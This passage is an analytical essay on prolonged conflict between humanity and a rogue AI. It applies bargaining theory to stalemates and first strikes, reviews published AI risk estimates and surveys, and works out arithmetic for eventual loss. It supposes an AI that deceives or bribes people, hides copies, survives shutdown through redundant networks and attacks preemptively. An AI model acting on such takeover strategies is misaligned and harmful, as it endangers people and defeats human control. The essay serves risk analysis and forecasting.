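The AI could be the declining side if, for example, it has lost access to data centres and its hardware is wearing out while people patch their machines and develop vaccines against its pathogens. It would then have the same reason to attack before it becomes too weak. A slow campaign to remove its copies, which would be sensible against an endemic AI, could therefore provoke it into ending a stalemate violently. People could reduce this danger by making the decisive improvements quickly or keeping them secret, although secrecy would also make the AI more likely to misjudge their strength.

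Even if neither side's strength is changing, a large advantage from striking first can leave no division of resources that both sides would prefer to attacking. Suppose the AI would have a 60% chance of winning everything if it attacked first and a 30% chance if humans did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting. The AI would need at least 50% of the resources to refrain from attacking, and humans would need at least 60%, which adds up to more than the total. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars between states, since the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The advantage might be larger in a conflict with an AI, which could attack thousands of networks at once before anyone could react.

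### Deals that would themselves change the balance

Some concessions make the other side stronger. In Fearon's example, the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and war followed. Powell (2006) finds that in disputes of this kind, as in preventive wars and surprise attacks, a large and rapid shift in power can make bargaining fail.

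Goldstein expects two disputes with an AI to take this form, one over the AI's desire to improve itself and the other over humans' desire to be able to switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a little of it would shift power a little. This may be too pessimistic. In a note to his paper, Fearon points out that strategic territory can cause war only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change a side's military chances. If the two sides could hand over computing power a few chips at a time, they could adjust the balance in small steps. A single switch that disables the whole AI would be much harder to bargain over, though a separate switch for each data centre would be easier.

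A side that is growing stronger can also preserve the peace by limiting its new strength. The chip replacement in *AI 2027* does roughly this. That settlement is well designed in bargaining terms because its enforcer, Consensus-1, provides the outside authority that Fearon's states lack, so neither side has to rely on the other's promises. It would be most vulnerable during the replacement, when one side might briefly be ahead. Both sides would also have to trust the enforcer instead of each other, and each would need to inspect it without the other tampering with it.

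### Limits on small fights

A standoff would probably include some fighting, such as a cyberattack on a port or a raid on a data center. A small fight is less likely to grow if both sides recognize the same stopping points. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called these focal points. They can be as simple as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, so each side can expect the other to notice them without negotiating.

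Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses total or limited war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

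He argues that humans and AI would lack most of the focal points that help states to hold back. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people could not threaten to answer an attack in kind. Its computers might also be inside human cities. He suggests creating focal points deliberately, perhaps by giving AI systems their own territory. He also suggests adapting an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city.

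A lack of focal points seems a weaker cause of war than the other two. Fearon writes that it is "farfetched" to think a small number of states would fail to avoid a war if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. An AI that can write software can presumably discuss which targets are off limits. Focal points would matter more if the AI refused to communicate, as the agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did, or if it consisted of scattered copies that nobody could speak for.

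### The middle range of AI power

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat. He compares conflict with a much stronger one to people stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses less as the gap in power widens.

A far stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. The bargaining range still exists at that extreme, but it contains almost nothing for humans. If an AI had a 0.99 chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.001 from the fighting itself, it would refuse any deal that left humans more than 0.011 of the resources. Humans would get even that small share only if the AI bothered to work out what they might accept, and a slight misjudgement by either side could eliminate it.

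Any forecast of a long standoff therefore assumes the AI stays in the middle range. Many people who expect AI to surpass human abilities think it would pass through that range quickly.

### Whether a superintelligence would soon break the stalemate

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI that improves fast enough to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. If a rogue AI could gain that lead within months, a stalemate would last only until it did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose to a superintelligence even though nobody can say how. Similarly, someone playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

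The standoff could end even before the AI gained its advantage, which strengthens this objection. If people believed that a decisive advantage was coming, they would have a strong reason to attack at once (the top row of the table above), and the AI might predict their attack and strike first. The stalemate would be short even if the AI never became superintelligent, provided that enough people with weapons believed it would.

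The chess comparison assumes a fixed game with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces can lose to a beginner, and a rogue AI might start with very few computers. Its improvement would also depend on hardware, energy and experiments, and people could deny it some of these. If it controlled factories and data centres that nobody dared to attack, it could probably improve much faster than if it were hiding on household devices. How long a standoff lasts therefore depends a good deal on what the AI holds at the start.

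### Defences based on physical and mathematical limits

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of a RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater dispute the idea that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent. They point out that it would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Some defences work regardless of the attacker's intelligence. For example, a message encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused reveals nothing but its length, however much computing power the attacker has. Similarly, even a superintelligence cannot send a command to a machine that has no way to receive it.

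If people could protect power stations, water systems and weapons in this way, an AI might become far more intelligent without becoming much more likely to win. The bargaining range would then stay roughly the same, and the standoff could last.

But proofs apply to idealized systems. In practice, somebody has to generate the random key, carry it to the other end and keep it secret, and an AI could bribe or deceive that person. A machine with no network connection still needs repairs and spare parts. An AI might also leave the protected systems alone and win another way, for instance by releasing a pathogen or building up its own industry. Physical limits rule out some actions even for a superintelligence, but it may be able to win without them.

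*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND work, contrasts hardening with older proposals to confine a superintelligence at its source. Defences that stopped a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against one that faithfully served a terrorist or a company trying to seize power. That breadth would make them extremely valuable, which is a good reason to try, but it also means they would have to withstand a great deal.

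According to Vermeer's work on countermeasures, the internet's redundant routes would keep people connected during an attack but would also help a rogue AI survive a shutdown. Physical limits can favour whichever side is harder to dislodge. This supports the idea that a standoff could last, but it does not show that humans would be in control.

### A balance maintained by aligned AI

Humans might also keep up with a rogue AI by using AI systems that remain on their side. Paul Christiano's 2019 "strategy-stealing assumption" is that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, and so gain influence in proportion to their resources. Under this assumption, if humans and their AI systems began with 99 percent of the world's resources, they could hope to end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

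In the two-period example, the change in humans' chance of winning leads to war. If both sides' AI systems improved at the same rate, that chance might stay close to 0.8, and humans would have no reason to fight early. A standoff could then survive even very rapid progress in AI.

Christiano treated this as an assumption and discussed ways it could fail. The most obvious is that aligning AI may be difficult, so that the systems people can trust are less capable than the ones they are fighting. The AI hunter that Vermeer considers might have this problem, but he notes that the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many devices. Nobody knows whether the hunter's advantage in computing power would outweigh its lower capability.

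Humans also have weaknesses that their AI systems can't overcome by copying the rogue AI's strategy. Humans need food and clean air and a rogue AI does not, so it could threaten to poison the environment, but the same threat would not work against it. Governments may also take weeks to approve a plan that the rogue AI could carry out in an hour. These problems are most serious when attack is easier than defence, because a rogue AI with 1 percent of the resources could then be able to kill everyone, even if humans held the other 99 percent.

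These arguments suggest that a long stalemate is possible but hard to count on. It seems most likely to last if humans hold most of the world's computing power and have capable AI systems they can trust. Without such systems, it is much more plausible that a superintelligence would soon break the stalemate, and hardened infrastructure might only delay this. When officials compare their inventories, a change in the gap between the two sides' computing power would be a better warning than an increase on either side.

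### AI rights as a route to peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes a different way to stabilize relations, which is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. In the paper's starting model, humanity and an AI each decide once whether to attack the other or ignore it, and both end up attacking. Legal rights would let them trade instead. Even if each trade were small, a war would end all future trades, so both sides would have more to lose by fighting.

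In his own paper, Goldstein connects this with the theory that trading partners are less likely to go to war. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic government, because democracies almost never fight each other. That pattern was observed among states run by humans, and it may not hold for voters that can copy themselves.

The starting model treats humanity and the AI as two unified players with perfect information, although both sides may be divided and misjudgement is one of the main causes of war. It also has only one round, so it cannot include a shift in power. When the AI is growing stronger, trade may help less than the proposal suggests. Suppose that in the two-period example, trade gives humans an extra benefit in each period, any war ends trade, and humans' chance of winning falls to 0.3. If the AI sets the later terms, it can take back much of the benefit by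 demanding a larger share of everything else. Humans would then prefer peace only if trade were worth more than 0.25 to them in each period, which is a quarter of all the disputed resources.

Owning property could also let an AI increase the shift in power. It could spend honestly earned money on computing power, much as a state can use valuable territory to build an army. Limiting what AI systems may buy would reduce this danger, but also what the AI gains from peace. If the AI eventually had no use for human labour, humans could trade only what they owned. That would protect them only while the AI would lose more by seizing their property than by paying for it.

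Both sides would have trouble enforcing an agreement. Courts can hold a company to a contract because the state is stronger than the company, but they could not do this to an AI that could defeat the state. A legislature could cancel an AI's rights after the next election, so the AI would have to trust future governments. Rights might be more credible if many human businesses also depended on them, since cancelling the rights would then hurt voters too.

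The proposal to grant property rights is more promising for AI systems that have not yet attacked anyone. Giving these rights to a rogue AI that had already killed large numbers of people would be politically very difficult, and other AI systems might learn that violence wins concessions. A ceasefire with limited trade, perhaps electricity in exchange for leaving hospitals alone, would be easier to agree on and to end. Each side could then see whether the other kept small promises before relying on it for a larger one, although an AI that expected to become much stronger would have good reason to keep the small ones even if it planned to break the larger one.

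## Finding where existing risk estimates put ongoing conflict

Most published estimates of AI risk have no separate category for an ongoing conflict, so readers have to work out where the forecaster would have counted one. They can write down the event, the damage threshold, the deadline, any condition attached to the estimate, and whether the harm has to be permanent. Then they can imagine that a rogue AI is still fighting at the deadline and ask whether that would count as a yes or a no.

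The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This estimate is easy to classify because extinction is permanent and requires the death of every human being. A war with a rogue AI still under way at the deadline, about 2036, would count as no extinction, even if it had killed billions of people. The summary at the top of the article gives the deadline as "this decade", which ends years earlier, so Hubinger's own words are worth checking.

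Other estimates from the same month are harder to classify. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without stating a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Read literally, Irving's figure includes a conflict that ends in extinction after a century, while Williams's excludes it.

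### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. All six steps would have to happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
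| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power against their designers' intentions are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
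| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A conflict with a rogue AI that was still going on in 2070 would pass the fourth step if the AI had done enough damage, but it would fail the fifth because humans would still hold some power. It would fall in the 8.1 percentage points between 13.5 and 5.4 percent, along with every failure that people corrected. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure before people contain them, and that recalls, new laws or even global bans will follow. He doesn't say how much of the remainder consists of corrected failures. If conflicts that had not ended by 2070 made up a tenth of it, their probability would be about 0.8 percent, and if they made up half, it would be about 4 percent, not far below his estimate for existential catastrophe.

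Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which people cannot remove an AI, or are unwilling to do what removing it would take, and end up sharing power with it. He calls these scenarios strange and does not analyse them in depth, but he thinks the situation would probably be dire by then and doubts that it would be stable. If he is right, some conflicts in the remainder would become permanent losses after 2070. He says that a later deadline would raise his estimate.

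The probability of ongoing conflict could be higher than 8.1 percent, because that figure leaves out some conflicts. An endemic AI that did $10 billion of damage a year would need a century to reach $1 trillion, so by itself it would probably fail the fourth step. It would then fall into the other 86.5 percent, together with worlds in which nobody ever builds dangerous AI. A conflict could also start even if not all of the first three steps held, for example if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity.

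In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but did not publish new figures for the individual steps. Suppose the new estimate is exactly 10 percent and the last step is still 95 percent. If the whole increase came from the first four steps, the remainder would grow to about 16 percent. If it all came from the fifth, because he had become more pessimistic about stopping a rogue AI, the remainder would shrink to about 3 percent. The overall estimate is therefore not enough to tell whether he now thinks ongoing conflict is more or less likely.

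An estimate can also omit the remainder altogether. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three steps and still gets about 5 percent. This version has no step for high-impact failures, so readers can't calculate how often such failures fall short of disempowerment. He also reverses the argument to estimate about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He loosely describes this kind of restatement as "we'll be fine", although the 95 percent would include a world still at war with an AI in 2070.

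These figures are too imprecise to support fine distinctions. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. The steps are much more useful for showing where a conflict would fit than for estimating its probability.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Perhaps the most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

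AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only about one in ten invitees replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

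The question has no damage threshold and no deadline, but it requires permanence, so respondents have to guess how a conflict would end. A conflict counts if humans eventually lose it, but not if they eradicate the AI. A conflict that never ends is harder to classify. An endless endemic state would be permanent but hardly severe. If an AI kept half of the world's resources in an endless stalemate, some respondents might count that as severe disempowerment, while others might not because humans would still govern the other half.

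AI Impacts also asks about the next 100 years. A war still under way in year 100 would probably count as a no, because nobody could yet call the disempowerment permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer from 2023 for this period as 14.4 percent and calls it "extinction risk", which leaves out the disempowerment part of the question. Readers who see only that label would wrongly conclude that the figure excludes outcomes in which humans survive.

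AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that respondents gave similar answers to four differently worded questions. In 2023, the median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This is good evidence that small changes in wording do not matter much. But all four questions are about outcomes close to extinction, so the answers can't show how respondents would classify a conflict that had not ended.

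One of the survey's questions offers five outcomes. It asks about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the mean answers as 23 percent for "extremely good", 29 for "on balance good", 21 for "more or less neutral", 18 for "on balance bad" and 9 for "extremely bad". AI researchers can evidently divide probability among several outcomes. But a respondent who expected an endemic rogue AI in a prosperous world could reasonably put that under "on balance good".

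The 9 percent for "extremely bad" is also well below the 16.2 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, though "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad. The groups who answered were not identical, but respondents may have given the worst outcome less probability because they could also choose a milder bad one. Adding a third outcome to a risk question could have the same effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end. The harm need not be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people in three years would count whether it was over or still going on. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related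 catastrophe of this size at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent.

A slow conflict can fall outside this definition. An AI that killed 1 percent of the world's population every year would kill about 5 percent in any five-year period and never reach the threshold, even though it would kill nearly a fifth of humanity in 20 years.

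The institute also asks about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert thinks this is 62 percent likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used an intermediate threshold. The study's examples of catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses, and the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that level within five years. Many ongoing conflicts would meet both definitions, but so could a single accident that lasted only a few hours.

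Extinction forecasts don't count conflicts that leave survivors. Forecasters in an earlier tournament run by the institute put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Subtracting that figure from the newer catastrophe forecasts would not give the probability of ongoing conflict, because the forecasters and dates differ and most of the difference could be disasters that end.

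The table shows how each definition would treat a conflict still going on at the deadline or, for the question without a deadline, ongoing conflict in general.

| Definition | Contested | Endemic | Stalemated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: permanent disempowerment by 2070 | No, but in the 8.1% if damage exceeds $1 trillion | No, and perhaps too little damage for the 8.1% | No, but in the 8.1% if earlier damage exceeds $1 trillion |
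| AI Impacts: no deadline | Depends on how it ends | Probably not | Unclear if it never ends |
| AI Impacts: within 100 years | Probably not | No | Unclear if it looks permanent |
| Forecasting Research Institute: catastrophe | Yes, if over 10% die within five years | Almost certainly not | Only if fighting before or during the standoff killed that many |
| Forecasting Research Institute: smaller event by 2050 | Almost certainly | Only if one event is large enough | Only if one event is large enough |
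| Extinction | No | No | No |

### Forecasters who agree but report different risks

Suppose three forecasters all see a 10 percent chance that humans permanently lose control to AI by 2100, a 10 percent chance that a conflict with a rogue AI is still going on then, and an 80 percent chance of neither. Asked for the risk of "losing control to AI", the first counts only permanent losses and says 10 percent. The second also counts ongoing conflict, because humans have already lost control of the AI they are fighting, and says 20 percent. The third adds only half of the chance of ongoing conflict, expecting humans to eventually lose half of those conflicts, and says 15 percent. An observer would probably conclude that the second forecaster was twice as worried as the first, and might look for a disagreement about AI capabilities that doesn't exist.

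Conversely, two forecasters may both say 10 percent when one expects a sudden takeover and the other expects decades of fighting that humans probably lose. They would disagree about whether to prepare hospitals to work without networks, since the first thinks there would be no time to use the preparations. A single number doesn't show this disagreement, so asking forecasters for the probability of each outcome is better than averaging their answers.

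### The case for yes-or-no questions

Forecasting organizations have good reasons to keep their questions binary, since a clear yes or no lets them find out who was right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts made for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay, errors that are hard to find when questions are vague.

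Clear rules for resolving forecasts sometimes produce results that look pedantic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The rule probably excluded something that many forecasters had in mind, but it also prevented an argument about whether they had been right.

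Another reason to leave existing questions unchanged is to keep their results comparable. The wording of the AI Impacts survey has stayed much the same across editions, and a new answer option would make it hard to tell whether a different result came from a change in opinion or from the new option. Carlsmith also says that defining his steps too precisely could artificially narrow the scenarios they cover.

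These are strong arguments for keeping the old questions, but they don't rule out adding a new one with three outcomes. Forecasters can score three outcomes with the Brier score, a standard measure that adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 5 percent to loss of control, 5 to ongoing conflict and 90 to neither, and another gives 5, 25 and 70. If a conflict is still going on at the deadline, their scores are about 1.72 and 1.06. A binary question about loss of control would give both the same score, although the second forecaster gave ongoing conflict five times the probability.

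The harder problem is deciding which outcome has occurred, and existing questions already have this problem. Nobody can confirm on a given date that a loss is permanent, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. People can only score a question if it describes conditions they could observe on the date it asks about.

### Wording for a third outcome

The new question could ask which of these statements is the first to be true on 31 December 2070:

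- Humans are extinct, or no human government can enforce its decisions against the wishes of AI systems.
- A rogue AI that has killed at least 50 people or done at least $100 billion of damage in total is still active, or governments are keeping emergency measures in force because they cannot show that it is gone.
- Neither of these is true.

The question would need to define a rogue AI, name who will judge the answer, and specify what counts as evidence that the AI is active, such as an attack that investigators have traced to the AI within the past year.

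The second statement uses the institute's thresholds for a smaller event but adds up the harm over time, so it includes an endemic AI that never does much damage at once. The clause about emergency measures covers an AI that has gone quiet. It would also wrongly count a government that kept its networks off for years after the AI had gone, but that error is probably acceptable because judges could see whether the measures were in force. No wording would catch a secret stalemate like the one in *AI 2027*.

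If the judges disagreed, the organizers could use a method the Forecasting Research Institute has tried, asking forecasters to predict what share of a panel will choose each scenario. The organizers would need to report the answers carefully, because someone who expects 30 percent of a panel to call a conflict ongoing does not necessarily think there is a 30 percent chance of a conflict. The institute first presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and was thanked in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* for correcting this.

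The first statement leaves out the word "permanent", so its probability is not an estimate of existential risk. A second question could ask for the chance that humans never regain control if either of the first two statements is true. Nobody could score the answers for a very long time, but they would let readers distinguish a forecaster's expectations about conflict from their views about who would win.

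Organizers could also ask about 2030 and 2035 to get scores sooner. If no conflict occurred, the forecasters most confident that none would occur would score best, but their scores would be little evidence of how well they would judge a conflict that did begin.

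## Calculating risk when a conflict can continue for years

Someone who has to report a single risk figure may have to do so before a conflict with a rogue AI has ended, but they can estimate how often such conflicts would end in recovery and how often in permanent loss. The estimate requires only two rates and some arithmetic.

### Three states and two rates

In the simplest model, the world is in one of three states: ongoing conflict, eradication or permanent loss. Each year, an ongoing conflict has a chance h (the loss rate) of turning into permanent loss and a chance r (the eradication rate) of ending with the AI eradicated. If both rates stay constant and the end of the conflict is final, the chance of eventual loss is

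**h/(h + r)**

and the average length of the conflict in years is

**1/(h + r)**

Suppose h is 2 percent and r is 3 percent. Of 100 conflicts under way in January, two end in loss by December, three end in eradication and 95 continue. The next year, the same percentages apply to the 95. Whichever year a conflict ends in, there is a two in five chance that it ends in loss, so the chance of eventual loss is 40 percent. Since 5 percent of the remaining conflicts end each year, the average conflict lasts 20 years.

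The chance of eventual loss depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If h were 0.2 percent and r were 0.3 percent, the chance of loss would still be 40 percent, but the average conflict would last 200 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on who would probably win while their estimates of how long the conflict would last differed by a factor of ten.

These inputs and those in the examples below are illustrative guesses, and the results show only what those guesses imply.

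### The difference between 2, 4 and 7 percent

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a major AI attack, made up of a 2 percent chance of immediate permanent loss, a 3 percent chance that people eradicate the AI straight away, and a 5 percent chance of ongoing conflict. The risk of permanent loss is 2 percent if ongoing conflict counts as recovery and 7 percent if it counts as loss. With the rates above, 40 percent of the ongoing conflicts eventually end in loss. That adds 2 percentage points to the immediate losses, so the total risk is 4 percent.

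| Years after the attack | Permanent loss | Ongoing conflict | AI eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Eventually | 4.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

After ten years, the conflict is slightly more likely to be undecided than to have ended in human defeat. A forecast of permanent loss within ten years, like many published estimates, would be 2.8 percent and would leave out the chance that humans lose later.

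The two shortcuts are the extreme cases of the model. Counting ongoing conflict as recovery means assuming a loss rate of zero, and counting it as loss means assuming an eradication rate of zero. Any other pair of constant rates gives a total between 2 and 7 percent. If the loss rate were 0.5 percent instead of 2, the total would be about 2.7 percent. If the eradication rate were 0.5 percent instead of 3, the total would be 6 percent.

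### If the AI returns after apparent eradication

In the model so far, people are always right when they declare the AI gone. Suppose instead that 30 percent of eradications fail, and that each failure restarts the conflict at the same rates. That figure matches the chance that the AI has survived after two quiet years in the earlier example with an unknown detection rate, so it isn't especially pessimistic.

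Of 100 conflicts, 40 end in loss the first time and 60 end in apparent eradication. Eighteen of those 60 eradications fail, and the renewed conflicts lead to about seven more losses. A few of the 18 go through the cycle again. The losses eventually add up to about 49 out of 100. If q is the share of eradications that fail, the formula becomes

**h/(h + r(1 − q))**

The failures have the same effect as lowering the eradication rate from 3 to 2.1 percent a year. They also lengthen the fighting from an average of 20 years to about 24, not counting any time the AI spends dormant.

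In the worked example, the total risk rises from 4 to about 4.4 percent. But people who think they eradicated the AI straight away could also be wrong. If 30 percent of those apparent early successes fail too, the total is about 4.9 percent.

The renewed conflict might have different rates from the first. If the AI had learned from its defeat and the loss rate doubled to 4 percent after the first return, the chance of eventual loss would be about 52 percent. The loss rate could also fall, because people would have learned from the first conflict too.

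A dormant period changes the record at any given date without changing the eventual odds. Ten years after the attack, some of the conflicts that officials had listed as eradicated would be dormant and would restart later.

### Rates that change over time

Constant rates are convenient but probably wrong, because a rogue AI could work to raise the loss rate and lower the eradication rate while people tried to do the reverse. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. The danger from contamination also tends to decline on its own.

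The rates can also appear to change when they are constant. Suppose half of conflicts have a 20 percent chance of ending each year, half have a 1 percent chance, and nobody can tell which kind they are in. After 20 years, almost all the quick conflicts are over, so one that is still going is more than 98 percent likely to be slow. People should then expect it to last roughly another century, although at the start they would have expected an average of about 50 years. If a conflict has already lasted a long time, that is therefore some evidence that it will last much longer.

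A conflict may also move between states with different rates of loss and eradication. For example, suppose an endemic AI cannot win directly, but each year it has a 1 percent chance of being eradicated and a 1 percent chance of gaining enough strength to make the conflict contested. A contested conflict has a 10 percent chance of loss each year, a 5 percent chance of eradication and a 15 percent chance of becoming endemic again. The chance of eventual loss is then about 44 percent from the contested state and 22 percent from the endemic one. An official who reported only the endemic AI's current loss rate, which is zero, would miss that long-run risk.

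The most hopeful possibility is that the loss rate falls. Suppose people never eradicate the AI but the loss rate, which starts at 2 percent a year, declines. The chance of avoiding loss up to time t is

**exp(−H(t))**

where H(t) is the total of the loss rates up to that time. If H(t) keeps growing without limit, loss is eventually certain. If it approaches a finite number, there is a lasting chance of survival.

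| How the loss rate changes | No loss after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 14% | About 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
| Falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30 and so on | 62% | 40% | 10% |
| Halves every 10 years | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the bottom row, the total rises by about 0.14 in the first decade, 0.07 in the second and 0.04 in the third, and it never exceeds 0.29. Almost all the danger comes early. In the middle row, the loss rate also falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total low. The first century looks nearly as safe as in the bottom row, so people living through it might not be able to tell which row described their situation.

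If the loss rate halves every ten years and the chance of eradicating the AI stays at 3 percent a year, the chance of eventual loss drops from 40 to about 18 percent. But the eradication rate could also fall, for example because the surviving copies are the best hidden. If both rates halve every ten years, there is about a 49 percent chance that the conflict never ends. The 5 percent chance of ongoing conflict then divides into about 1 percent eventual loss, 1.5 percent eventual eradication and 2.4 percent endless conflict. Including the immediate losses, the risk of permanent loss is about 3 percent, plus however much of the 2.4 percent is bad enough to count as permanent loss.

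### The harm done while the conflict lasts

A conflict can do enormous harm even if the AI is eventually eradicated. In the worked example, if an ongoing conflict killed a million people a year, the average conflict would kill 20 million. With a 5 percent chance of a conflict, the expected toll is one million deaths, none of which are counted in the 4 percent risk of permanent loss. If attacks and countermeasures together cost 5 percent of world output each year, the average conflict would cost a full year's output.

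The danger from emergency powers is harder to estimate. Governments might need to search homes, control communications and seize computers, and some might never give up these powers. A risk calculation can include this danger as a third way for the conflict to end. If an emergency government had a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent dictatorship, and the original loss and eradication rates still applied, about 36 percent of conflicts would end in loss to the AI, 9 percent in dictatorship and 55 percent in eradication. If the dictatorship destroyed most of humanity's potential, the chance of permanent loss would rise from 40 to 45 percent, even though the AI had become no more dangerous.

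Restrictions on computing might do little visible harm in any one year, but the harm could add up. If they reduced economic growth from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, people would be about 18 percent poorer after 20 years than they would otherwise have been, and 63 percent poorer after a century. The economy might catch up quickly after the rogue AI was eradicated, but that would not help patients who had died because medical research slowed down.

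Whether lost potential matters more than the direct harm from the conflict depends on how long the conflict lasts. A 20-year delay hardly affects a future of a million years, but a permanent restriction could remove most of that future's value without killing anyone.

### When endless conflict counts as an existential catastrophe

A usable test, based on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition and Greaves's thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, is how much of the expected value of humanity's future an endless conflict would destroy.

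Suppose a permanent stalemate leaves humans with half of the resources they would otherwise have had, and they must spend a tenth of that half on defence. If value is proportional to the resources people can use freely, they lose 55 percent of it, so the stalemate is an existential catastrophe under the 50 percent threshold but not under the 90 percent one. If the AI instead confined humans to Earth and took everything else, someone who thinks most of the potential value lies in settling space would call this a catastrophe under both thresholds, even if people on Earth were prosperous and safe. Someone who cares mainly about a flourishing civilization on Earth might not call it a catastrophe at all.

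Now suppose an endemic AI kills 100,000 people a year out of eight billion and reduces world output by 0.5 percent. Almost everyone would live much as they would have without it, so the future would lose perhaps 1 percent of its value. That loss is far below either threshold for an existential catastrophe. But the AI would kill 100 billion people over a million years, so the harm would still matter.

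Calling a conflict "stalemated" or "endemic" does not by itself establish whether it is an existential catastrophe. An endemic AI might do almost no damage only because people had permanently banned powerful computers. If they needed those computers for most of what they could have achieved, the ban would be an existential catastrophe. Gruetzemacher notes that scenarios in which people can never regain control would vary in severity and would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Many would probably still leave humanity with a disappointing future.

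Whether the conflict is really permanent also matters. A stalemate with a 0.1 percent chance each year of breaking down into permanent loss, and no chance of eradication, would last a thousand years on average. If humanity could otherwise have expected to survive for a million years, the stalemate removes 99.9 percent of its expected future. The stalemate is therefore an existential catastrophe from the start, even if it seems very stable and living conditions are excellent.

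In the example where both rates decline, if half of the endless conflicts destroy most of humanity's potential, they add 1.2 percentage points to the 3 percent risk of permanent loss, for a total of about 4.2 percent. This is close to the original 4 percent, but it comes from very different beliefs about how the conflict would go.

### How continuing risk lowers the value of survival

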